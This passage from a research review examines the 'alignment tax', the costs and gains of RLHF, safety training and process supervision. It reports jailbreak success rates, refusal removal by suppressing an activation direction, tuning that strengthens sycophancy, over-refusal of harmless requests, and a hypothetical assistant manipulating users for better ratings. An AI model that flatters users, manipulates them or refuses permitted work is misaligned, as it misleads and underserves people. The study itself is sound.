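| French to English (BLEU) | Zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | Few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | Few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining data removed much of the tax and hardly changed the labellers' preferences. The size of the remaining tax depended on the prompt. On DROP, the model trained with this mix trailed GPT-3 by 12 points without worked examples but by only 2 with them, so it still had most of the ability that seemed to be missing but needed examples to show it. Examples made less difference on translation, so the model may have lost some of its ability there.

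The results in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gave rise to the phrase "alignment bonus". Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke the model into doing harm (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response, so that training could steer the model away from it. The team trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on both kinds of data and compared them with base models on seven benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, trivia, common sense and story completion.

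The small models had what the team called severe alignment taxes. At 13B and 52B parameters, the trained models were better on zero-shot tasks and about the same on few-shot ones. TriviaQA was the only benchmark on which RLHF didn't help the large models. The team answered the question of whether alignment training compromises capabilities with "an almost-categorical no", at least for large models.

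The effect changes sign with model size, so results from small models may not generalise to larger ones. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this change may be partly an artefact. Nearly all the responses that crowdworkers judged came from 52B models, so the preference model was trained on little text like that of small models and may have scored it inaccurately.

### Elicitation or new capability

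The worked examples in a few-shot prompt already show a base model what kind of answer is wanted. If RLHF improves only zero-shot scores, it has probably taught the model to recognise what people want and added little to its ability to do the task.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines post-training as eliciting a capability when it makes the model more reliable at behaviour the base model could already reach, and as creating one when it expands what the model can reach. A higher score after training could result from either.

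The early experiments point mostly to elicitation. Askell and colleagues' prompt improved coding in the large models without changing a single parameter. When Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to a 52B code model, it solved more HumanEval problems, but simply giving the model a prompt of the same kind, with a couple of coding examples, helped slightly more. In the InstructGPT study, an hour's work on a few-shot prompt reduced the model's win rate against GPT-3 from 85% to 71%. On the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, a lead of d points corresponds to a win rate of

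1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so the lead fell from about 300 points to about 155. By this rough measure, one good prompt gave GPT-3 half of what it had lacked.

Bai and colleagues suggested a way to measure the difference. During RLHF, the reward rose roughly in proportion to √D_KL, where D_KL is the divergence of the model's responses from those of the initial model. Small adjustments should produce this pattern. If training shifts the probabilities of responses by a small step s, the average reward changes in proportion to s. The divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so it grows in proportion to s², which makes the change in reward proportional to the square root of the divergence. The team tentatively proposed that while this relation holds, training is concentrating the model on part of what it already does. They called the underlying question subtle and perhaps ill-defined, and their proposal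 remains a conjecture.

RLHF also did not elicit everything the models could do. The researchers reasoned that a model that really followed instructions helpfully should do as well without worked examples as an unaligned model does with them, because an explanation of the task should be enough. Their models were very far from that. Even on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, RLHF closed slightly less than half of the gap.

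OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides a second check, on a much stronger model. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Some exam scores rose and others fell. For example, the score on a local round of the US chemistry olympiad rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, while the SAT mathematics score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. A single exam has few questions, so chance may account for much of these changes.

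Picking an option from a list requires little skill at following instructions, so the comparison mainly measures exam knowledge, which RLHF left about where it was. OpenAI found it difficult to compare the two versions fairly on free-response questions, because its way of collecting the answers probably favoured the version that follows instructions. Most people use a chat model to write free responses, so the multiple-choice comparison leaves out the task where a gain in usefulness would be largest. An unchanged average also can't rule out other losses, such as the narrower range of responses that Bai and colleagues noticed after RLHF.

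*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5 as programming agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The base models could already do several parts of the job, but the post-trained versions were more reliable at editing the code, testing it, recovering from mistakes and submitting a result. The MiMo base model often kept exploring the code without ever making a useful edit. The base and post-trained models ran inside different software, so the comparison can't show how large the effect of post-training was.

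*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports a better-matched test on a much narrower task, applying written criteria to 300 items. Seven base models and their post-trained versions received the same six worked examples. Post-training helped on some criteria and made almost no difference on others, and the 32B base model did better than its post-trained version. This again fits the idea that worked examples can replace much of what post-training provides.

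The case that training creates new capabilities is stronger for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) discusses two findings from 2025 that seem to conflict. In one, the trained models did much better than their base models on the first attempt, but the advantage often disappeared when both could make many attempts, because the base model eventually found many of the same solutions. In the other, researchers designed tasks for which the base model had the component skills but had never seen them combined. Reinforcement learning taught the model the combinations, and these carried over to new tasks. Whether training creates a capability may therefore depend on what the base model could do beforehand. This kind of training rewards correct answers, so any capability it adds is weak evidence that making a model safe also makes it more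 capable.

Post-training can also strengthen unwanted tendencies. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on questions where the prompt asserts a wrong answer. The tuned version was more inclined to go along with the user and no better at finding the right answer. The attention heads (components that move information from one part of a text to another) that retrieve the right answer were almost the same in both versions, but those that carry the stated opinion were stronger in the tuned one. The ten strongest of these in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Selecting the strongest heads in the tuned model exaggerates the difference, and across all heads of this type the increase was closer to a third.

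Taken together, the early studies of large models suggest a large negative tax on usefulness and a tax of about zero on capability.

### Helpfulness training and harmlessness training

These studies show that safety training makes models more useful only if the safety part of the training produced some of the gain. InstructGPT doesn't support that assumption because, as Bai and colleagues point out, it had no harmlessness training. While collecting the training data, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed the order for the final evaluation, but by then the model had learned to follow most instructions, including harmful ones.

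InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at doing what the prompt asked, even when the request was harmful. The toxicity scores of the 175B models show this (higher scores are worse). When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT scored 0.196 and GPT-3 scored 0.233. When it asked for text that was as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 scored 0.285. Without either instruction, the scores were almost the same, at 0.234 for InstructGPT and 0.231 for GPT-3. InstructGPT was also more truthful in some respects. On tasks such as summarising, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. If "aligned" means only that a system tries to do what its user wants, InstructGPT is good evidence of a negative tax, but it doesn't show whether refusing to help someone do harm makes a model less useful.

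Bai and colleagues isolated the effect of harmlessness training by comparing models trained only on helpfulness data with models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. When crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, they preferred the helpful-only models, which were also far easier to provoke into harmful responses. Harmlessness training therefore had a positive tax in the same study that made the alignment bonus famous. The team concluded that there is "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". This is true of base models, but not of the helpful-only models, which crowdworkers found more helpful.

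Bai and colleagues ran the benchmarks only on models trained on both kinds of data, so the gains can't show which part of the training caused them.

The preference models showed the same conflict. One trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting which response was less harmful, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at predicting which was more helpful. One would expect this if the helpful response to a request for help with a bank robbery is a good plan, since that is also the more harmful response. Training on a mixture of the data taught the preference model when to favor helpfulness and when to favor harmlessness, and large models learned this more easily. When the team gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

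Some results are more favourable to harmlessness training. Askell and colleagues' prompt of fourteen conversations included no example of an assistant refusing a harmful request, yet it made large models do better on tests of harmlessness. Playing a polite assistant seems to make a model somewhat more cautious. In another test, by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers preferred the helpful-and-harmless model's responses to those of professional writers 56% of the time, and the helpful-only model's 51% of the time. But the team had selected the responses with a preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and many of the writers' prompts were easy, harmless questions, on which caution is unlikely to make a model less helpful. Crowdworkers' ratings may also fail to reflect how much it matters to businesses that a chatbot doesn't insult their customers.

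Part of the tax came from how Anthropic collected its data. In the red-teaming conversations, crowdworkers always picked the more harmful response, so the models learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a good reply to a dangerous request. Refusing was an easy way to score well, and some early models recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training. They also hoped to collect examples in which the assistant explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it. They expected better data to narrow the gap between the two kinds of model, but thought caution would still reduce performance somewhat.

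## What safety and preference training still costs

Since Bai and colleagues measured the losses from harmlessness training, researchers have found others, and many have studied whether better training could avoid them.

Early work focused on forgetting. Training a network on new data changes parameters it uses for older tasks, so it can get worse at them. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested for forgetting in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They tuned it to follow instructions and then ran a simple form of RLHF, in which the model wrote several responses to each prompt and trained on the one that a reward model scored highest. They compared the results with the instruction-tuned model, so any losses came from preference training alone. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common-sense reasoning improved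 at first and then declined as well.

The team compared several remedies, including stopping early, penalising large parameter changes and training only a small set of added parameters. All of them reduced the forgetting, but they also gave up some of the reward. The best trade-off in nearly every comparison came from averaging the model's parameters before and after RLHF:

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

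Here θ₀ are the parameters before RLHF, θ are the parameters after it, and α sets how much of the change to keep. Averaging the two sets of parameters also did better on two of three benchmarks than replaying pretraining text, the fix OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues suggest that these layers represent basic features, such as word meanings, which both kinds of task need. Two models that rely on partly different features tend to make different errors, so their average can be more reliable than either. The team therefore let α differ between parts of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, a 7B chat model, this raised the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. Some of the tax remained, but learning people's preferences can't have required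 the part that averaging removed.

### Before and after, or with and without refusals

Later work focuses more on safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is the score on a set of general benchmarks, θ_pre is the pretrained model and θ_safe is the model after safety training. Their experiments use a different baseline from the one in the formula. They start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two released chat models that had already gone through post-training, and add safety training on 10,000 examples. The results therefore measure the cost of extra safety training. Anything the original developers' safety training had cost is already missing from the starting score.

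The table shows the results of training on demonstrations and then on pairs of better and worse responses. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, IFEval measures how precisely a model follows instructions, and MMLU and GPQA contain exam questions. The columns marked "projected" show results from the team's own method, explained below.

| Benchmark | Llama, start | Llama, trained | Llama, projected | Qwen, start | Qwen, trained | Qwen, projected |
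| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrongReject | 56.59 | 99.87 | 94.48 | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 |
| IFEval | 67.28 | 43.25 | 57.67 | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 |
| MMLU | 71.07 | 69.00 | 70.00 | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 |
| GPQA | 22.90 | 26.94 | 27.95 | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 |

Ordinary safety training hardly changed general knowledge, but instruction-following scores fell by 24 points on Llama and 12 on Qwen. The team also reports an "average gain" of 34% for this version of Qwen, although most of its general abilities declined. This average is not evidence of a negative tax, because it combines safety and general benchmarks, and a large improvement in safety can outweigh the losses.

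Comparing a model's scores before and after a training stage measures the stage's total effect on the score but doesn't show why the score changed. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right before safety training. Afterward, it refuses ten and gets 72 of the other 90 right. Its score has fallen by eight points, but it still gets 80% of the questions it answers right, so the drop comes from refusals rather than lost ability.

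Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, isolated refusals by removing them. A chat model's tendency to refuse depends largely on one direction in its internal activations. The researchers used versions of four open models whose altered weights suppress that direction and leave most other abilities intact. They gave the original and altered versions harmless requests that look dangerous, and asked another model, GPT-5-mini, which response was more helpful. For a language L, they define the safety cost as

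Cost_L = P(M_unaligned ≻ M_aligned | L)

which is how often the judge prefers the version without refusals.

This baseline approximates a helpful-only model, which outsiders can rarely get from a developer. It also separates the effect of refusals from the model's other weaknesses, since a weakness such as poor Thai appears in both versions. But if safety training damaged the model's mathematics, the comparison won't show it, because both versions have the same damage. The before-and-after formula would detect the damage, as long as the "before" model predates the training that caused it.

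Yoon and colleagues also built a cleaner baseline by training two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. They added 20,000 ordinary instructions to one copy's training data and 20,000 English safety examples to the other's, so the copies differed only in those 20,000 examples. On English requests, the judge preferred the copy without safety training 57.9% of the time. Few studies include such a pair, because it requires training the model twice.

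### Lost reasoning ability

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and *Safety Tax* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that safety training makes them worse at reasoning. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five safety training methods on versions of DeepSeek-R1 and averaged the scores over five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The 7B model scored 65.5 before safety training and between 60.0 and 63.5 after it. The 14B model lost 0.8 points with the best method and 9.0 with the worst. The researchers were comparing these methods with their own, so they had less reason to tune them well. Even so, the wide range suggests that much of the loss depends on the method.

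Several newer methods try to prevent the loss by restricting how safety training can change the parameters. At each training step, an algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compute one gradient g from safety data and others from a small set of general tasks. They then remove the part of g that lies along the general-task gradients:

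g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general-task gradients. A small step changes the loss on a general task by approximately the inner product of the step and that task's gradient, and the correction makes this product zero. The approximation gets worse as the parameters move, so the method recomputes U every few steps. It recovered nearly all the lost instruction following on Qwen and about 60% on Llama. On Qwen, however, the MMLU score ended lower than with ordinary training.

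Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, restrict the change to each layer instead. A layer with weights W turns inputs K from general tasks into outputs WK. If safety training changes the weights by Δ, and ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer treats those inputs exactly as before. The team computed K from 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and programming. In practice there are hardly any directions that these inputs don't use at all, so the method also permits changes along directions that they use very little.

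Niu and colleagues tested the method on two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Scores on six of seven general benchmarks changed by about a point or less on both models. The score on the seventh, AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, fell by 2.9 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An older method, SafeRLHF, reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a mathematics benchmark from 74.8 to 44.6, while the new method left it at 75.1. Both methods took their safety data from the same public dataset, so most of that 30-point drop came from the older method. But when the team raised the number of examples used to build K from 500 to 2,000, general performance improved and safety declined, because a larger K leaves fewer directions free for safety training.

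Sun, Liu and colleagues say that their method, SAVeR², effectively eliminates the tax on reasoning. They define that tax as

T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

where J measures reasoning performance, θ₀ holds the parameters before safety training and θ those after it. The definition sets every gain to zero, so it rules out a negative tax. The method trains on safety and reasoning problems together, and corrects the safety gradient g_s only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient g_r:

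g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

The average reasoning score fell from 65.5 to 64.8 on the 7B model and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 on the 14B model. But the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Without the gradient correction it would have been 32.5, so the correction prevented only about a sixth of the drop.

The baseline is also too easy to beat. SAVeR² trains the model on additional reasoning problems, which a rival could use without the safety data. For a given training step, the team's derivation compares the combined update with one that uses only the reasoning gradient, but the benchmark results compare the finished model with the one before any of this training. The 14B model's small gain therefore can't show that safety training improved its reasoning.

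*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a good training recipe. The system attacks a model, collects the attacks that succeed, tries different ways of training on them and keeps the safest resulting model that passes a check on general behaviour. It then repeats the process on that model. The average success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns and wasn't used in training, fell from 86% to 31% across four models.

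Three of the models did as well or better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and their scores on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro changed by between −0.9 and +2.3 points. The fourth, Ministral-3-14B, fell from 71.2 to 66.2 on GPQA-Diamond and from 73.4 to 70.1 on MMLU-Pro. These are single runs, and the GPQA-Diamond loss is ten of 198 questions. Chance may explain part of that loss but probably not all of it, because two other safety methods also lowered Ministral's scores on both benchmarks.

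Zheng and colleagues' check required a new model to follow instructions and answer harmless requests about as well as the original. It didn't test reasoning or knowledge, so a training recipe could damage either and still pass. Ministral also started as the least safe of the four models by most measures. A model that needs more change to become safe may lose more of its other abilities, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also easy to attack at the start and kept its reasoning scores.

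### Refusing legitimate requests

A model can keep its reasoning ability after safety training and still refuse ordinary requests. Sun, Liu and colleagues measured how often versions of the 7B DeepSeek model refused harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. SafeChain and STAR-1 are safety datasets from other researchers. The safety score is the average over two benchmarks.

| Version of the 7B model | Harmless requests refused (%) | Safety score |
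| --- | --- | --- |
| Before safety training | 4.67 | 51.68 |
| SafeChain | 2.00 | 59.32 |
| STAR-1 | 35.00 | 94.26 |
| SAVeR² without harmless lookalikes | 47.67 | 98.99 |
| SAVeR² with harmless lookalikes | 22.33 | 96.05 |

Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, each with a helpful answer, more than halved the false refusals but lowered the safety score by three points. The model still refused almost five times as many harmless requests as it did before safety training. A method that appears to preserve reasoning can therefore still make a model considerably less useful. None of Niu and colleagues' fourteen benchmarks tests for false refusals, so it is unclear whether their method has the same problem.

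ReSI's results suggest that resisting attacks and complying with harmless requests conflict less than this table implies. Qwen3.6-27B complied with 96.0% of harmless requests before training and 98.8% afterwards, while the success rate of attacks from the WildJailbreak benchmark fell from 11.1% to 0.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also improved on both measures. Compliance fell by 2.8 percentage points in each of the other two models. When a candidate model refused too much, Zheng and colleagues' system could pair harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form, so that the model could no longer tell which to refuse from the wording alone.

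Refusal counts also miss some of the helpfulness lost to training. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, refusals accounted for most of the difference between the original and altered models on the hardest set of requests. On the two easier sets, the models refused about equally often, yet the judge still preferred the altered ones. When both models answered, the judge's most common reasons for its preference were more usable detail and fuller coverage of the question. A user who gets a vague answer may never learn that the model could have given a better one.

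### Variety and confidence

Some losses don't show up in benchmark accuracy or refusal rates. Before post-training, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. When it gave an answer a probability of 80%, the answer was right about 80% of the time. OpenAI reported that calibration was worse after post-training. Bai and colleagues had already noticed that RLHF narrowed the range of a model's responses. These losses matter little to someone who wants a single good answer, but the narrower range matters more to a writer who asks for ten different plots, and the worse calibration to a doctor who needs to know which answers to check.

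OpenAI's comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show how much of the lost calibration came from safety training. The newer methods may not prevent such losses either, because they protect only the abilities researchers choose. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues used only helpfulness data for the general-task gradients, Qwen's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, stayed well below its starting level. With truthfulness data instead, accuracy nearly recovered, but instruction following got worse. A developer who cares about variety would have to measure it and include it in what the method protects.

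### Who bears the cost

Yoon and colleagues translated their requests into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. On Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, safety training reduced usefulness more in these languages than in English, and on Llama-3.3-70B the difference was smaller. In most cases, speakers of these languages lost more usefulness than English speakers and also got less protection. Most of the models gained about as much safety in Chinese as in English, but they usually lost more usefulness in Chinese.

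Qwen3-32B showed the opposite pattern. The judge preferred the version without refusals 57.4% of the time in English and 47.9% on average in four other languages. The researchers attribute this to safety training taking effect less often outside English, so the smaller loss of usefulness came with weaker protection. Their own pair of 8B models, whose safety data was entirely in English, showed a similar drop, from 57.9% in English to 41.6% in other languages. The judge could declare a tie, so a figure below 50% doesn't prove that users were better off with the safety-trained model.

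The evidence on languages is limited because GPT-4o translated the requests from English, so they may miss what people in Hanoi or Cairo actually ask. One native speaker per language checked the judge's verdicts, and only in English, Korean and Chinese. Wrongful refusals can also depend on whom a request is about. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Im and colleagues in which models wrongly refused harmless requests that mentioned particular nationalities, religions or minorities. These refusals therefore disadvantage some of the people they were partly meant to protect. A developer who tests mainly in English, on requests that mention no such group, will underestimate the alignment tax.

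### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues found that the alignment tax on benchmarks disappeared as models grew, but newer evidence is less clear. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on pairs of better and worse responses, instruction following fell by 6.5 points at 0.5B, 2.2 at 3B and 1.1 at 7B. When they trained the models on demonstrations of safe behaviour, the 7B model lost the most, 7.0 points, compared with 5.4 at 0.5B and 3.3 at 3B.

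Sun, Liu and colleagues ran the largest test, applying SAVeR² to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Their main results for this model include no mathematics or programming scores, where a loss of reasoning would be easiest to see.

In these experiments, researchers usually add a short round of safety training to a finished chat model, which trains it heavily on safety and little on anything else. Large developers mix safety data into the other stages of post-training and can adjust the whole process if something gets worse, so the small-model results may overstate the forgetting in frontier systems. The results are less informative about false refusals, because a developer who fears a scandal may accept more of them than a researcher would. Outsiders can't check by removing a closed model's refusals, because that requires its weights.

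Frontier developers may also have stopped short of the safety level the experiments aimed for. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, X-Teaming attacks succeeded 57% to 85% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, compared with 17% to 43% for the four models trained with ReSI. It is unknown how much usefulness the frontier models would lose by matching that resistance.

### Side effects and intended costs

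Forgetting is mostly a side effect of poor methods. Averaging parameters reduced it without further training, and two methods that used the same safety dataset produced mathematics scores 30 points apart. Refusing harmful requests does not require a model to get worse at mathematics. Much of the narrowing of responses is also a side effect of poor methods, although some of it is what users want.

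False refusals are partly a side effect too. Better training data can teach a model that killing a computer process harms nobody. But some requests give no clue to the user's purpose. A security engineer and a burglar may ask how to open a particular lock in the same words, and a model given only those words has to help both or refuse both. Better training can't remove this problem. A developer can reduce it by finding out who the user is or by restricting some abilities to approved customers, but both measures have drawbacks.

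When a model refuses to help a paying user with a weapon, it is less useful to that user, as the safety training intended. A method that restored this usefulness would undo the safety training. Yoon and colleagues exclude such requests from their safety cost because a helpful answer would be harmful, and ordinary capability benchmarks don't include them either. A developer could therefore eliminate every loss measured in these studies and still have customers who want dangerous answers leave for a rival willing to give them.

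## Process supervision: a negative tax that did not decide what was adopted

In 2023 a team at OpenAI claimed a negative alignment tax for process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning. The team compared it with outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final answer. This comparison is fairer than most of those behind the claims about RLHF, because a rival might use outcome supervision but wouldn't use a raw base model.

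### Grading answers and grading steps

Suppose a model has to find 16/64 of 20 and writes three steps:

1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. Cross out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom, which leaves 1/4.
3. A quarter of 20 is 5.

The answer is right, but the second step is invalid. The same trick would turn 36/64 into 3/4, but the correct value is 9/16. Outcome supervision compares the 5 with the answer key and labels the whole solution correct. Process supervision labels the first step correct and the second incorrect.

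Developers can train a reward model on either kind of label. An outcome reward model reads a solution and estimates the probability that its final answer is right. A process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the usual way to score a whole solution is to multiply these:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the three steps above get 0.99, 0.05 and 0.98, the solution's score is their product, about 0.05. Multiplying slightly favours short solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, while twenty give 0.67.

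Developers can use a reward model to pick the best of many solutions, or to train the model that writes them, using reinforcement learning as in RLHF. Only the training can change how a model reasons, so testing how step rewards affect a model's reasoning requires training the model with them.

### The first comparison

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers, using a 70-billion-parameter base model. To get step labels, they asked people to read the model's solutions beside a reference solution and mark the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced only 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, so the team started its process reward model from the parameters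 of the trained outcome reward model.

The team measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems where human raters found at least one wrong step in the model's solution. For example, one problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model worked out that he uses six masks a day, wrote that there are "2 days in a day", and doubled six to get the correct answer, 12.

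Each model in the table wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the team chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. "Imitation" means training on human-written solutions, which Uesato and colleagues count as process supervision because it covers every step.

| Training of the solution writer | Method of choosing | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
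| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement from the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement from the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

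Models trained only on final answers got nearly as many problems right as models trained by imitation, but they more often reached a correct answer through a wrong step. Human step labels added little once the team had an outcome reward model. The trace error rates in the last two rows are too uncertain to tell apart. The 3.8% in the last row could be as low as 0.5% if both raters had to see a mistake, or as high as 7.1% if only one did.

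The outcome reward model did so well because it had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer-based labels used to train it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the final answer and compare it with the solution's.

In the last row, the model that writes solutions was itself trained using step rewards. It proposed 96 candidates for each step, the process reward model picked the best, and the team trained the model on the resulting solutions. When it then gave a single answer with no selection afterwards, its final-answer error was 34.4%, down from 41.1% after imitation alone. Training with the outcome reward model instead reduced the error to 31.2%. Process supervision therefore had a positive tax of about three points in this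 test, although the small number of step labels may explain this.

### The claim of a negative tax

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with many more labels, harder mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and stronger models fine-tuned from the base version of GPT-4. Human labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The training set contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

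Most of these solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model, so the labellers were usually marking a mistake the reward model had missed. In a later test on small models, the team estimated that one label on a solution chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on random solutions. Labellers stopped at the first mistake, which kept the work manageable and limited how much more information process labels contained than outcome labels.

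To test a reward model, the team had it pick one solution per problem from a large pool, and a program checked the final answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, including Lightman and colleagues' results on exams more recent than GPT-4's training data.

| Test | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, 500 problems, 1,860 solutions each | 78.2 | 72.4 | 69.6 |
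| Recent science and mathematics exams, 234 problems, 100 solutions each | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The process reward model's advantage on MATH grew with the size of the pool. On one problem, the solution writer found the correct value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100° about once in a thousand attempts. A pool of 1,860 would contain about two correct solutions, far too few to win a vote, but the process reward model picked one out. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it rates highly. The process reward model held up better, though it could also accept wrong solutions, such as one that counted five ways for two people to exchange balls of the same colour when there were ten.

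These scores don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as many, chosen at random, while the process model's were selected to be difficult. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with models pretrained using roughly 200 times less computing power. The large process reward model replaced the human labellers, which made it practical to label the same solutions in three ways. One set of labels marked the first mistake, another recorded only whether the large model had found any mistake, and the third recorded whether the final answer was correct.

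Labels that marked where the mistake was worked best at every amount of data. Labels that only marked a solution as wrong came second, ahead of the answer check, which accepts solutions like the one with the crossed-out sixes. Both kinds of label came from the same judge, so the gap between them shows the value of knowing where a solution went wrong. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so the reward model learns little from a label that doesn't locate it.

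Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax", and thought this could encourage developers to adopt it. They cautioned that it is "unknown how broadly these results will generalize beyond the domain of math." OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), likewise limits the claim to mathematics.

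The experiments support only the accuracy half of the claim. Reward models trained with process supervision chose correct answers more often than those trained with outcome supervision. The researchers argued that process supervision is also safer, because rewarding each step favours reasoning that people endorse and can follow, while rewarding outcomes may favour any trick that gets a good result. They didn't test whether process supervision makes a model less deceptive or less likely to cheat.

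They couldn't have tested it with these experiments, because they used a fixed model to write the solutions and never trained that model on the step rewards. They deliberately left reinforcement learning for later work. OpenAI's announcement is misleading on this point, because it describes process supervision as directly training the model to produce reasoning that humans endorse. Uesato and colleagues had trained a solution-writing model on step rewards, but the misbehaviour they measured was bad arithmetic.

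The accuracy comparison also leaves out the cost of the labels. A program can check answers to MATH problems for almost nothing, but producing 800,000 step labels takes a great deal of skilled work. In the terminology of Jan Leike, one of the project's researchers, the method had a negative performance tax and a positive development tax.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers and rewarding sound reasoning mostly favour the same solutions. Uesato and colleagues expected the two kinds of reward to favour different behaviour in other settings. For example, an assistant trained to maximise user satisfaction could raise its scores by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, the assistant earns no extra reward when an action later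 changes what users want, so training gives it no reason to cause such changes.

This is a good argument for process supervision as a safety method, but it also implies that the tax may be positive where safety matters most. An assistant that doesn't manipulate its users may get lower satisfaction ratings than one that does. A company that judges its products by those ratings would see process supervision as a loss.

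Process supervision also requires someone who can tell a good step from a bad one. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where a developer can reward a layout for using little power and space without knowing why it works. Step-by-step feedback would require a chip designer's knowledge, and would discourage good ideas that the designer didn't understand. They conclude that process-based methods will be competitive in general only if people get better at understanding such work, perhaps with help from AI.

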